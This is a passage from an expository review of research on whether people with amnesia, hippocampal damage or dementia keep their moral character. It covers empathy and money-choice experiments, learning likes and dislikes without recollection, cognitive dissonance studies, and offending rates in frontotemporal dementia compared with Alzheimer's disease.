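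The questionnaires measured several aspects of empathy, and the patients did worse on some than on others. They averaged 14.7 out of 28 for taking another person's point of view, compared with 22 for three healthy people of the same age, sex and education. For sympathy with people in need, they averaged 20.3 out of 28, compared with 23. This second difference was not statistically reliable, and a group of healthy older adults in an earlier study had averaged 20.8. But the patients scored much lower on a questionnaire about how strongly other people's emotions affect them.

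Relatives of two of the patients also filled in the questionnaires. One rated a male patient's sympathy at 25, well above the 19 he gave himself and higher than any of the three healthy people rated themselves. The other rated a female patient's sympathy at 16, below the 19 she gave herself.

Because patients might not remember how they usually behave, Beadle and colleagues also tried to arouse empathy on the spot in two of the three. Each patient listened to one recording of a man chatting about his day and another of a man breaking down because it was the anniversary of his son's death. Two matched healthy volunteers rated how sympathetic and compassionate they felt on a five-point scale. One volunteer's ratings rose two points more after the second recording than after the first, and the other's rose one point more. The patients' ratings rose no more after the second recording than after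 the first. Yet both patients reported feeling one point sadder after hearing the grieving father, so he evidently moved them, although they did not describe what they felt as sympathy.

In a second test, the patients read notes that they believed other players had written, and then divided $10 with each player. One player described running errands and being followed by a car. The other described just learning that they had a skin cancer that might kill them. Seven healthy people gave an average of $4.14 to the first player and $5.71 to the second. One patient gave each player $4, and the other gave each $6.

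The patients were about as generous overall as the healthy people, giving away an average of $10 across both games compared with $9.85. But they did not give more to the person in greater need. This looks like a problem with applying a value to particular circumstances, though part of it may lie in moral feeling, since their sympathy ratings did not rise after the note about cancer either. The result is very tentative because there were only two patients, and because the increases among the healthy volunteers varied so much that no increase at all was only about one standard deviation below their average.

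Beadle and colleagues suggest that people may need the hippocampus for social emotions such as empathy but not for basic ones such as sadness. ML's results are evidence against this. Staniloiu and colleagues found no difficulty with empathy or perspective-taking in his questionnaires, except that other people's distress upset him unusually little. He has had memory problems all his life, so he may have learned other ways of understanding people.

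McCormick and colleagues report in their review that patients with hippocampal damage also generally do well on tests of whether they can work out what someone believes or notice a tactless remark. The researchers suggest that general knowledge about people may be enough for such tests. They cite a patient with lifelong amnesia who could infer what strangers were experiencing but had trouble with people she knew. This makes sense if episodic memory helps people tailor their understanding to a particular person. General knowledge is enough to guess that a cancelled holiday is disappointing, but a kind patient who couldn't remember that her brother had been dreading the trip might console him when he was pleased.

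### Judgments of other people's character

*Detestable or marvelous?* (Croft, Duff and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment on strangers' characters that Rubin and colleagues reviewed, in which patients with hippocampal damage changed their ratings most. Croft and colleagues had predicted that the patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage would change their ratings least. They had not predicted the extreme ratings in the hippocampal group, so that result is more in need of confirmation.

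Rubin and colleagues attribute these ratings to missing memories. These could be memories of other people, such as a rude colleague who later turned out to be grieving. They can't be memories of how the same person behaved before, because nobody in the experiment knew the people they were judging.

The patients in the dilemma study also judged each story by their immediate reaction. In ordinary life, someone who fails to moderate first reactions could become unforgiving after one offence or too trusting after one favour.

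### Money now or later

Researchers can use decisions about money to test whether people with amnesia care about the future. If K.C. lived in a permanent present, he might spend what he had and ignore the consequences. This would matter for moral character because a person with no concern for the future would have little reason to keep a promise or avoid later harm.

Psychologists measure this concern by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum after a delay. Someone who would accept $60 today in place of $100 in a year treats the delayed money as worth 40 per cent less. Most people discount delayed rewards, and they discount them more as the delay grows. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, plotted K.C.'s choices for rewards of $100 and $2,000 over delays of up to ten years. They reasoned that a man trapped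 in the present should discount the future much more steeply than other people, and that a man with no sense of time should always take the larger sum. K.C.'s choices fell well within the range of 18 healthy people. Three other people with amnesia, including D.A. and H.C., also made normal choices.

K.C.'s stated attitudes were consistent with his choices. On a questionnaire about living for the pleasures of the moment, he scored in the lowest one per cent. He also seemed sensitive to possible regret. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but switch to the larger prize when the chances fall to 25 and 20 per cent, possibly because they expect to regret giving up a sure thing. K.C. was as prone to this switch as anyone else. He could not name any regrets of his own, but he knew that a person who felt regret might "try to make it right."

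Imagination does affect some of these choices. Healthy people become more patient if they first picture how they will spend the money, for example on a theatre trip in two months. Patients with hippocampal damage do not, according to McCormick and colleagues' review. They seem to value the future normally but lack the extra patience that comes from picturing it. This is similar to the proposed explanation of the hard dilemmas, but the evidence here is better because researchers varied whether people pictured the future instead of asking them afterwards whether they had.

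Amnesia has a clearer effect when people have to learn from the results of earlier choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which pay large rewards but lose money in the long run, while others pay less but come out ahead. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) found in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour* that K.C. never came to prefer the better decks. He was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk when they then gave him a gambling task that does not depend on remembering earlier results, so his trouble with the first task probably came from his memory rather than recklessness.

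Other patients did no better when they could choose the next card without delay. Rubin and colleagues think these patients moved to another deck whenever they lost. An observer who saw only the losses might have called the patients irresponsible.

All these tests concern the patient's own money. Someone can be willing to wait for money and still be selfish towards other people, so K.C.'s normal choices are not evidence of generosity or honesty. But they do make it harder to argue that a person needs episodic memory to have lasting concerns and act on them.

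The experiments also don't show whether any harm comes from losing memories or from losing the ability to imagine, because patients like K.C. lose both. The two may not contribute equally, since *Morality across time* reports that, in general, people's memories of their own past contain moral content more reliably than the futures they imagine.

### From hypothetical dilemmas to conduct

A person's answer to a hard moral dilemma does not measure how good they are. It is a judgment about an imaginary act, in a situation few people will ever face, and thoughtful people disagree about whether to shoot the sailor. A patient who refuses may be as conscientious as a healthy person who agrees.

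The stories about selfish harm look more relevant because they describe clearly callous acts, such as leaving an injured hiker to protect one's car seats. The patients rejected every one, which shows that they still knew such acts were wrong, but not that they would have stopped the car. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage typically reject these acts too, and some of them behave very badly in daily life. The story about the wallet would be a better guide to ordinary honesty, but McCormick and colleagues reported only an average for all eleven impersonal stories, so we can't tell how many patients would have kept the cash.

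Laboratory tests also leave out much of what makes good conduct difficult for someone with amnesia. The stories were short, and none of the men reported trouble following them, whereas looking after a sick neighbour requires remembering for weeks what one has offered to do.

Observation of daily life can fill part of this gap. Suzanne Corkin wrote that H.M. had "high moral standards" in his personal conduct. When she asked him about the surgeon whose operation had destroyed his memory, he said he was glad that what the surgeon learned had helped others. This was a generous answer, although H.M. may have had little sense of how much he had lost.

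Researchers could measure conduct more directly by leaving a wallet where patients and healthy volunteers will find it and recording who hands it in. Even that test would need careful interpretation, because a patient might pocket the wallet meaning to return it after the session and then forget he had it.

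## Learning attitudes and values from events that are not remembered

A patient with amnesia who pocketed a wallet and forgot about it might still feel uneasy a week later around the psychologist who accused him of stealing it. If forgotten events can change what people like, fear or trust, people with amnesia can keep acquiring attitudes whose origin they can't explain. Forgotten events may also have shaped part of everyone else's character, since nobody remembers much of early childhood.

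### Fear and liking without recollection

In the best-known demonstration, Édouard Claparède, a Swiss psychologist of the early twentieth century, hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome as they shook hands. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, recount that she refused to shake his hand the next day, although she had no conscious memory of the prick. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* calls the report anecdotal, and other retellings differ in the details. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* says she was reluctant to shake hands, not that she refused, and that this happened "some time later" rather than the next day.

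Gustav Störring, a German psychiatrist, described a similar reaction in the 1930s. After gas poisoning, his patient B. forgot new experiences almost at once, but he fled from a treatment room even though he could not recall what had happened to him there. Other doctors later disputed whether B.'s amnesia came from brain damage.

Learning to avoid a pin or a treatment room is far from moral learning. The case of an American patient known as Boswell is closer, because he learned about people. He had lost the inner part of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, and could not learn new facts or faces. *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* (Tranel and Damasio, 1993) reports an experiment in which he met people who acted in a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant way. He later saw pairs of photographs, one of somebody he had met and one of a stranger, and had to pick the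 person he would like better. He did not remember meeting any of them, but according to Turnbull and colleagues he chose the pleasant person almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and almost never chose the unpleasant one.

Boswell's amnesia was so severe that he is unlikely to have chosen based on a remembered scrap of conversation, as a patient with milder amnesia might. However, the result comes from only one patient.

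*The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Johnson, Kim and Risse in which patients with Korsakoff's syndrome saw two men's faces and heard a story about each. One man had done noble things, such as saving someone's life, and the other had done bad things, such as abusing his wife. Between two hours and twenty days later, the patients could recall almost nothing about either man, yet 78 to 89 per cent of them, depending on the session, preferred the good one. Olson and colleagues also mention a patient with hippocampal damage who kept such feelings about faces after reading one sentence about a kind, disgusting or aggressive act by each person.

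These patients disliked a man for how he had treated his wife, not for anything he had done to them, so their dislike looks more like a moral attitude than the fear of a pin does. But they must already have disapproved of wife-beating when they heard the story. They formed a new attitude towards one man by applying a value they already held, and the experiment does not show that anyone can acquire a new value this way.

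The evidence is more mixed on whether tastes survive when people lose memories from before their illness. *The Remains of the Day* describes Andrea, a man with dissociative amnesia who had trouble recognising food by sight or taste but still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Another patient, a heavy smoker before the amnesia, stopped smoking as soon as it began.

### Moods that outlast their cause

A forgotten event can also affect someone's mood. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed patients with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage sad film clips on one day and funny ones on another. There were five patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*.

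The patients described their emotions before the films, immediately afterwards, and again 20 to 30 minutes later. Five to ten minutes after the films ended, the researchers tested the patients' memory of them. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports that the patients recalled few details, if any, but that the emotion lasted the full 20 to 30 minutes. Healthy people stayed happy for about as long, but Memory Key, a website about memory research, notes that their sadness faded sooner. Perhaps healthy people can shake off the sadness by remembering that it was only a film, which patients can't do if they don't know why they are sad.

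Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. Ten of the patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, a summary by the Danish dementia centre Videnscenter for Demens. Four patients could recall nothing about the sad films, but Discover magazine reports that all four still felt sad after the memory test and three still felt sad half an hour later.

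Unlike a mood, however, an attitude is directed at something. Someone who feels low for half an hour after a funeral scene has not come to dislike anything. Lingering moods also can't explain the preferences of Boswell and the patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which lasted for days or weeks and concerned particular people, so those patients must have stored something about each face.

This matters in practice for people who care for patients with dementia. Turnbull and colleagues warn that some carers criticise patients, assuming they will forget it. The patient may well forget the remark but still dislike the carer because of it.

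### Learning from mixed experience

The people Boswell met were consistently pleasant or consistently unpleasant, but most people in real life are a mixture. A sister may be generous with money and careless about keeping secrets, and anyone deciding how far to trust her has to combine many conflicting experiences.

K.C. never came to prefer the better decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. The task is a rough test of this ability, because every deck sometimes pays and sometimes costs money. In principle, a player could do well without remembering individual cards, by keeping a single running value for each deck and raising it after a win or lowering it after a loss.

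At least one patient, SL, who became profoundly amnesic after a stroke, seems to have learned in something like this way. Turnbull and colleagues report that he did the task in three successive weeks and performed about as well as healthy people or better, even though the experimenters changed which decks were good between sessions. He could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Mr A, a man with Alzheimer's disease, also did consistently better than chance over three weeks.

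Most patients do worse than SL. In one study of eleven people with damage to either the inner temporal lobes or the base of the forebrain, only two developed a preference for the better decks. The five patients already mentioned, who seemed to change decks after every loss, didn't develop one either. SL may therefore be a rare exception.

These results suggest that people with amnesia can learn to trust someone who is always kind more easily than they can form a settled view of someone who is usually kind. The patients who rated strangers as very good or very bad after a single act, in the experiment that Rubin and colleagues reviewed, seem to have had a similar difficulty. However, the gambling studies used cards and did not ask anyone to judge an acquaintance, so their results may not apply to judgments of people.

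### Choices that change preferences

People may also learn what they like from their own choices. In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Leon Festinger explained such changes with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes don't fit what they have done, realise where the discomfort comes from, and adjust the attitude. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would work out a stranger's. On either theory, the person has to remember the behaviour, so someone with amnesia who has forgotten a choice would have no reason to change their attitude because of it.

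Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 amnesic patients and 12 healthy people of similar age. Six of the patients had damage to the inner temporal lobes and six had Korsakoff's syndrome. The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants ranked 15 small art prints from the one they liked most to the one they liked least.
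2. After three minutes of naming American cities, they chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair consisted of the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other of those they had ranked 6th and 12th. This was one of six such choices, and the other five involved new prints.
3. After naming some foreign cities, they ranked the 15 prints again according to how they felt at that moment.
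4. They tried to pick out the four prints from the choice, and to say which ones they had chosen.

| Result | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise of the chosen prints | 1.13 ranks | 0.86 ranks |
| Average fall of the rejected prints | 1.20 ranks | 1.12 ranks |
| Spread (rise plus fall) | 2.33 ranks | 1.98 ranks |
| Picked out the four prints (chance is 27%) | 25% | 33% |
| Knew whether a print was chosen or rejected (chance is 50%) | 44% | 91% |

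The patients' preferences spread apart at least as much as the healthy people's, although the patients could not say which prints they had chosen. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change their attitudes to fit their behaviour without remembering the behaviour. They allowed that the change might have happened at the moment of choice, while the patients were still aware of choosing. Even then, the new preference would have outlasted the memory of the choice.

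The memory scores are less impressive than they look. The last row of the table covers only the prints that people correctly picked out. The patients picked out an average of one each, so their 44 per cent is based on about a dozen answers. The healthy people did little better at picking out the prints, so they too had forgotten much of what happened.

Chen and Risen raised the more serious objection that this kind of experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, explain why. Ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like, and a choice gives extra information about it. Suppose a woman rates holiday destinations on an eight-point scale. Her liking for Rome averages 6 and her liking for Athens averages 4, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and this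 morning she happens to give both cities a 5. When she has to choose between them, she picks Rome because she prefers it. If she then rates them again, her most likely answers are 6 and 4. Rome has gone up a point and Athens down a point, even though her liking for them hasn't changed.

Lieberman and colleagues did include a comparison set of prints, which people ranked twice without making a choice, and these rankings hardly changed. But the comparison does not remove the problem, because without a choice nothing distinguished the prints people really preferred from those they had merely overrated.

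A better control is to have people rate everything twice before choosing. If the items they later choose have already risen between the two ratings, the choice can't have caused the rise. Chammat and colleagues used this control with 20 healthy people choosing between holiday destinations. Choosing widened the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected destinations only when people correctly remembered what they had chosen and rejected. When they had forgotten, the gap was no larger than in the control condition.

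Chammat and colleagues then found the same pattern in 12 patients with memory impairment and moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus. For choices the patients had forgotten, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected options grew considerably, as in the 2001 experiment, but it grew just as much when both ratings came before the choice. Brain scans of the healthy group also linked the effect to activity in the left hippocampus during the second rating.

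This is strong evidence that the 2001 result could have arisen without any change in preferences. It is weaker evidence that people with profound amnesia never change their preferences in this way, because Chammat's patients had only mild impairment, of the kind that often precedes dementia. It is also hard to separate remembered choices from forgotten ones. Someone who can't remember what they chose may guess that it was whatever they like best. If a choice really had shifted a patient's preferences, the shift would help the patient guess correctly, and the researchers would count the choice as remembered. To reduce this risk, Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered only if the person was right about both items, and in a stricter analysis also required that the person felt they remembered it. The result held, but the patients were right about only 26.8 per cent of their choices,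 when guessing would have given 25 per cent.

It is still uncertain whether people's forgotten choices change what they like. The same objection does not apply to Boswell's preferences, because the experimenters, not Boswell, decided who would be pleasant to him.

### The first years of life

Healthy adults have also lost part of their past, since they can't remember their first few years. Turnbull and colleagues date most adults' earliest memories to between two and a half and four years of age. Researchers disagree about why. Some emphasise the slow development of the hippocampus, while others emphasise language, since a child who can't yet put an event into words may find it harder to recall later.

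Babies probably do record at least some events. In 2025, researchers at Yale scanned infants' brains while the infants looked at pictures. In infants aged about one and older, the hippocampus was more active for pictures that they later seemed to recognise. Some early memories may therefore remain in the brain in a form that adults cannot retrieve.

Childhood amnesia also differs from amnesia that prevents new memories from forming. A three-year-old can usually talk about yesterday's birthday party, and may remember for weeks that she made her brother cry. She forgets these events only later. So if she grows up kind because of what happened when she was three, this shows that a disposition can outlast the memory of the events that formed it, but not that she could have acquired it without remembering anything at the time.

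There is good evidence that infants learn emotionally from early on. They form attachments to particular adults, so they must learn who is likely to comfort them. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that infants may be able to learn this way well before the hippocampus can support lasting memories of events. It is harder to show that what infants learn at that age still affects them as adults.

Some of the best evidence comes from the English and Romanian Adoptees study, which followed children adopted by families in Britain from severely deprived Romanian orphanages. Those who had spent more than six months in an orphanage were more likely than other adoptees to be overfriendly with strangers, and the difference lasted into early adulthood. The oldest were about three and a half when they arrived in Britain, so most of them probably remember little or nothing of the orphanage.

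But deprivation affects children's nutrition and brain growth as well as what they learn about people, so the overfriendliness may come from physical damage rather than from anything they learned. It also isn't a moral failing. Such a study can show that the early years have lasting effects on how people behave towards others, but it can't trace an adult's honesty or cruelty to particular forgotten experiences.

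It is also unclear how much moral feeling infants have before they learn anything. Olson and colleagues cite experiments in which babies of three to six months preferred characters that helped others over characters that hindered them. A group of several dozen laboratories has since tried to repeat the finding with hundreds of infants aged roughly six to ten months, and found no such preference.

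### Growing up without normal episodic memory

People whose hippocampus was damaged early in life provide better evidence on whether someone can become good without remembering the events that taught them. The best-known is Jon, a British man who was born very prematurely and had breathing difficulties at birth. Each half of his hippocampus is about half the normal size. He grew up with above-average intelligence and good general knowledge, but he remembers little of his own life as something he lived through.

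A child like Jon could plausibly develop a moral character. He could learn some rules as facts by hearing them repeatedly, such as that he should ask before borrowing a toy. Feelings learned without recollection, like Boswell's, might make him uneasy about hitting people even after he had forgotten the last time he did it. His parents would also remember events for him. If he lied to his grandmother last week, his mother could remind him when he is about to lie again.

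H.C. and ML, who have both had memory problems all their lives, fit this account. H.C. is warm and has close friends, and ML is, if anything, too trusting, so early hippocampal damage evidently does not always make a person cold. Neither resembles the callous young adults whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in early childhood.

There is very little other evidence. Researchers have studied Jon's memory for decades, but nobody seems to have published a study of how he or anyone like him learned to share, tell the truth or feel guilty. Nobody seems to have compared adults with this condition to their siblings on a test of fairness or promise-keeping, either. Siblings would be a particularly useful comparison because they grew up with the same parents and much the same rules.

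Even a well-designed study of these three could not show that a person can develop a moral character with no episodic memory, because each still has part of the hippocampus. Any of them may have remembered a quarrel just long enough to learn from it.

### From likes and dislikes to principles

If forgotten events do leave people with lasting likes and fears, those feelings can contribute to their values, but a liking is not yet a principle. Unlike a feeling about a particular person, a belief in fairness can be applied to people one has never met, and can sometimes lead someone to treat a person fairly despite disliking them.

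Olson and colleagues showed healthy people 40 faces, each with a sentence about the person. Some had done something good, such as stopping to help a driver whose car had stalled, and others something bad, such as leaving a restaurant without paying. The rest had simply had good or bad luck, such as finding $5 on the ground or being stuck in a lift for three hours. Participants rated how much they liked each person from 1 to 6, either straight away or after about 20 minutes of puzzles and other tasks.

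| Participants | Good | Bad | Lucky | Unlucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 students, rating at once | 4.78 | 2.15 | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| 54 students, rating after a delay | 3.52 | 3.34 | 3.57 | 3.42 |
| 24 older adults, rating after a delay | 4.05 | 2.47 | 3.95 | 2.74 |

Students who rated the faces at once slightly preferred the unlucky people, presumably out of sympathy. After the delay, both groups preferred the lucky ones, though they had forgotten most of what they had read. The older adults matched faces to the right type of sentence only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

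Olson and colleagues suggest that the older adults came to associate each face with a general good or bad feeling from the sentence paired with it, and that they kept the feeling but forgot the reason for it. This would explain why they liked a man who had been stuck in a lift only a little more than a man who had cheated a restaurant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. It was very small among the students, and no older adults rated the faces immediately, so older people may have been less sympathetic to the unlucky from the start. None of the participants had amnesia, but the likely mistake, disliking people for their bad luck, is important for people who do. A patient may dislike a neighbour because he once lied to her or because he once brought her news of a death, and she can't tell which. She may hold his bad luck against him even though she sincerely believes it is wrong to do that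 to anyone.

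## Dementia and frontal damage compared

Profound amnesia is rare, but dementia is common, and two forms of it begin differently. Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampus and nearby cortex first, so the earliest sign is often trouble remembering recent events. A person in the early stages may ask the same question three times over lunch. Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia starts in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, and it affects the ventromedial prefrontal cortex early. Its first signs are changes in conduct and feeling. A person in the early stages may take food from a stranger's plate at lunch but still remember the meal well.

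Researchers have found that people with frontotemporal dementia tend to lose their moral character earlier than people with Alzheimer's disease. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if people needed episodic memory to keep their moral character.

### Judgments and feelings about harm

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, compared 26 people with mild frontotemporal dementia, 26 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people, most of them patients' spouses. Participants rated how wrong 24 acts were, such as selling someone a defective car, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). The average totals were 62 for frontotemporal dementia, 66 for Alzheimer's disease and 64 for healthy people. These totals did not differ reliably, so the patients with frontotemporal dementia evidently still knew moral rules.

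Everyone then heard two stories about a runaway trolley that was about to kill five workmen. In one, they could hit a switch to send it down another track, where it would kill one man. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path.

| Said they would | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the switch | 21 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
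| Push the stranger | 15 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

People who would push the stranger explained that it saved more lives. As with the submarine dilemma, this answer is not in itself a sign of bad character. The patients with frontotemporal dementia hardly hesitated and expressed no discomfort about either decision, which is more worrying.

Other studies have mostly had similar results. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies, including the trolley study. They concluded that people with frontotemporal dementia tend to favour sacrificing one person to save several and feel less distress about it, while people with Alzheimer's disease usually remain averse to harming someone directly. In one study, however, 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia made much the same choices as other people, although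 61.5 per cent of them felt "extremely good" about what they had decided. Another exception was Mr U, a 58-year-old patient who had little empathy but still reasoned impartially and altruistically.

Frontotemporal dementia also changes how people weigh intentions. Patients judge people too harshly for causing harm by accident and too leniently for trying to cause harm and failing, as when a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison.

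Alzheimer's disease affects moral judgment. Capitani and colleagues include a study in which 25 patients did worse than healthy people in an interview about moral problems. The patients' scores were related to their abstract and spatial reasoning, but not to behavioural symptoms. Perhaps they had more trouble reasoning through moral problems than caring about them.

*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025) is one of the few studies to connect a laboratory task with conduct. It reports that patients with frontotemporal dementia were less averse to harming other people than patients with Alzheimer's disease were. They were also less averse to harming themselves, so they do not seem to have simply become more selfish. Patients who were less averse to harming others tended to break more rules in daily life, but they were not noticeably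 more aggressive.

### Theft, trespassing and other offences

The two diseases differ more clearly in how often patients get into trouble. For *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2015), Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest" and "shoplifting". They counted acts during the illness that broke the law or were improper enough to risk legal trouble. The table includes a third group, people with semantic-variant primary progressive aphasia, a form of frontotemporal dementia in which people lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are.

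| Behaviour | Alzheimer's disease (545) | Behavioural variant (171) | Semantic variant (89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these offences | 7.7% | 37.4% | 27.0% |
| An offence as the first sign of illness | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Theft | 0.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Traffic violations | 2.2% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| Sexual advances | 0.4% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Violence towards people | 2.0% | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Not all these differences reflect unusually bad behaviour. Liljegren and colleagues cite a traffic violation rate of 13 per cent among people aged 72 and over living in the community, so the behavioural-variant group's driving was unremarkable.

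The reasons for an offence can matter more than the offence. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a shop without paying. She had returned a pie there a few weeks earlier and been told she could exchange it another day. She told the police she had forgotten about the one she was carrying. On another occasion she wheeled a trolley of unpaid groceries out of a shop to give to a food bank. She still wanted to help people, but went about it badly. By contrast, a 59-year-old woman with frontotemporal dementia trespassed on someone's land every day because she enjoyed it, although she knew she might be prosecuted. She also liked emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching the pieces bounce.

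The semantic variant complicates the contrast between memory and character. It begins with a loss of semantic memory, and more than a quarter of the patients committed offences. One woman took money from strangers' purses and loose change from unlocked cars. Losing the concept of property might make theft easier, but the disease also affects part of the lower frontal lobes, and Liljegren and colleagues attribute the thefts to weakened self-control and a compulsive attraction to small objects.

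A more general problem is that doctors diagnose behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia partly from a decline in social conduct, so a group selected this way will include more offenders. To avoid this, researchers can sort patients by what a pathologist finds in the brain after death. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues, 2019) did so with 220 Swedish patients and found criminal behaviour in 42.0 per cent of people with any form of frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. The difference remained after adjusting for age and sex. The reviewers knew each patient's diagnosis when they read the notes, which could have influenced what they counted as criminal behaviour.

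*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies and found average rates of offending of 52.8 per cent in behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia and 12.3 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. The exact figures mean little, because some studies counted only arrests and others included urinating in public. But within studies that covered both diseases, the odds of offending were still about eight times higher in the frontotemporal group.

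### Limits of the evidence from Alzheimer's disease

A low rate of offending doesn't prove that a person's character is intact, because they may have lost the ability to offend. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, people with late Alzheimer's disease often can no longer carry out any coordinated crime.

Even the low rate needs qualifying. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish register studies of about 90,000 people, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and people with frontotemporal dementia both offended more than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, offending fell by up to half, probably because families took away patients' car keys and bank cards or because patients became too ill to offend, rather than because their characters improved.

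Alzheimer's disease also spreads well beyond the hippocampus, and many patients become apathetic, agitated or suspicious. An apathetic woman may stop telephoning a bereaved friend because she no longer feels moved to do anything. An agitated man may hit the nurse who is trying to wash him. These symptoms affect how patients treat others, but it is hard to tell whether the patients' values have changed. Suspicion can also result from memory loss itself. A woman who forgets where she hid her purse may accuse her daughter of taking it, although she disapproves of false accusations as much as ever.

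Carers supply much of the evidence, and they may leave out embarrassing incidents or excuse them as confusion. Their accounts of what a patient did are more useful here than their opinions on whether he is still the same person. But even an accurate report can mislead. In the Swedish study, patients with Alzheimer's disease were more likely than those with frontotemporal dementia to urinate or defecate in unsuitable places (30 of 101 against 21 of 119). Liljegren and colleagues think this was probably due to incontinence and severe confusion.

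People with mild Alzheimer's disease therefore provide better evidence than people in the late stages. Mendez's patients, for example, could follow the stories and explain their answers. Their aversion to pushing the stranger suggests that a person can lose much of their memory for recent events and still be averse to killing. But people at that stage usually still remember much of their early lives, so the finding does not show what would happen if they lost the memories of the events that formed their values.

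### Phineas Gage and later patients

A stroke, tumour or injury can cause frontal lobe damage that does not keep spreading. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848, an explosion drove an iron bar through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) retells the familiar version of the story, in which a serious and efficient worker became insolent, foul-mouthed and unable to stick to a plan, and his employers refused to take him back. His memory seems to have held up much better. Two weeks after the accident, according to a review by McCormick and colleagues, he recognised his mother and uncle and remembered several people who had visited him.

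Historians have good reasons to doubt parts of this story. Gage's doctor, John Harlow, published his main account of the change in character in 1868, eight years after Gage died, and very few other first-hand descriptions exist. Gage spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that required him to be punctual and deal with passengers. The historian of psychology Malcolm Macmillan argued that later writers embellished the case and that Gage may have made a considerable social recovery. Nobody examined his brain after death, and researchers who have reconstructed the bar's path from his skull disagree about how much of each frontal lobe it damaged. Even if Gage did swear and abandon plans after the injury, that would not show that he cheated people.

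Modern patients provide firmer evidence. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports tests of six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. The damage followed a burst blood vessel in four of them and surgery to remove a tumour in the other two. All six reacted weakly to emotionally charged pictures. From interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist judged that five had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had milder problems.

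The six patients with frontal damage read 50 stories, in the same categories that McCormick later used with hippocampal patients. All six refused every clearly selfish harm, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of looking after it. But on the 13 hard dilemmas, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of 12 healthy people. If a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes to a dilemma, a patient would have about an 82 per cent chance. The patients were also more willing to say yes than 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, so brain injury in general does not explain the result.

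Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew that they should save lives and avoid harming people, but lacked the feeling that makes most people hesitate when these rules conflict. This would explain why the patients gave normal answers to the selfish stories, since neither rule supports abandoning the baby.

But a lack of feeling can't explain everything about such patients. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than others, apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that these patients feel too little for other people but too much when someone provokes them. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involves real money, while the dilemmas are imaginary.

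### Damage in infancy and in adulthood

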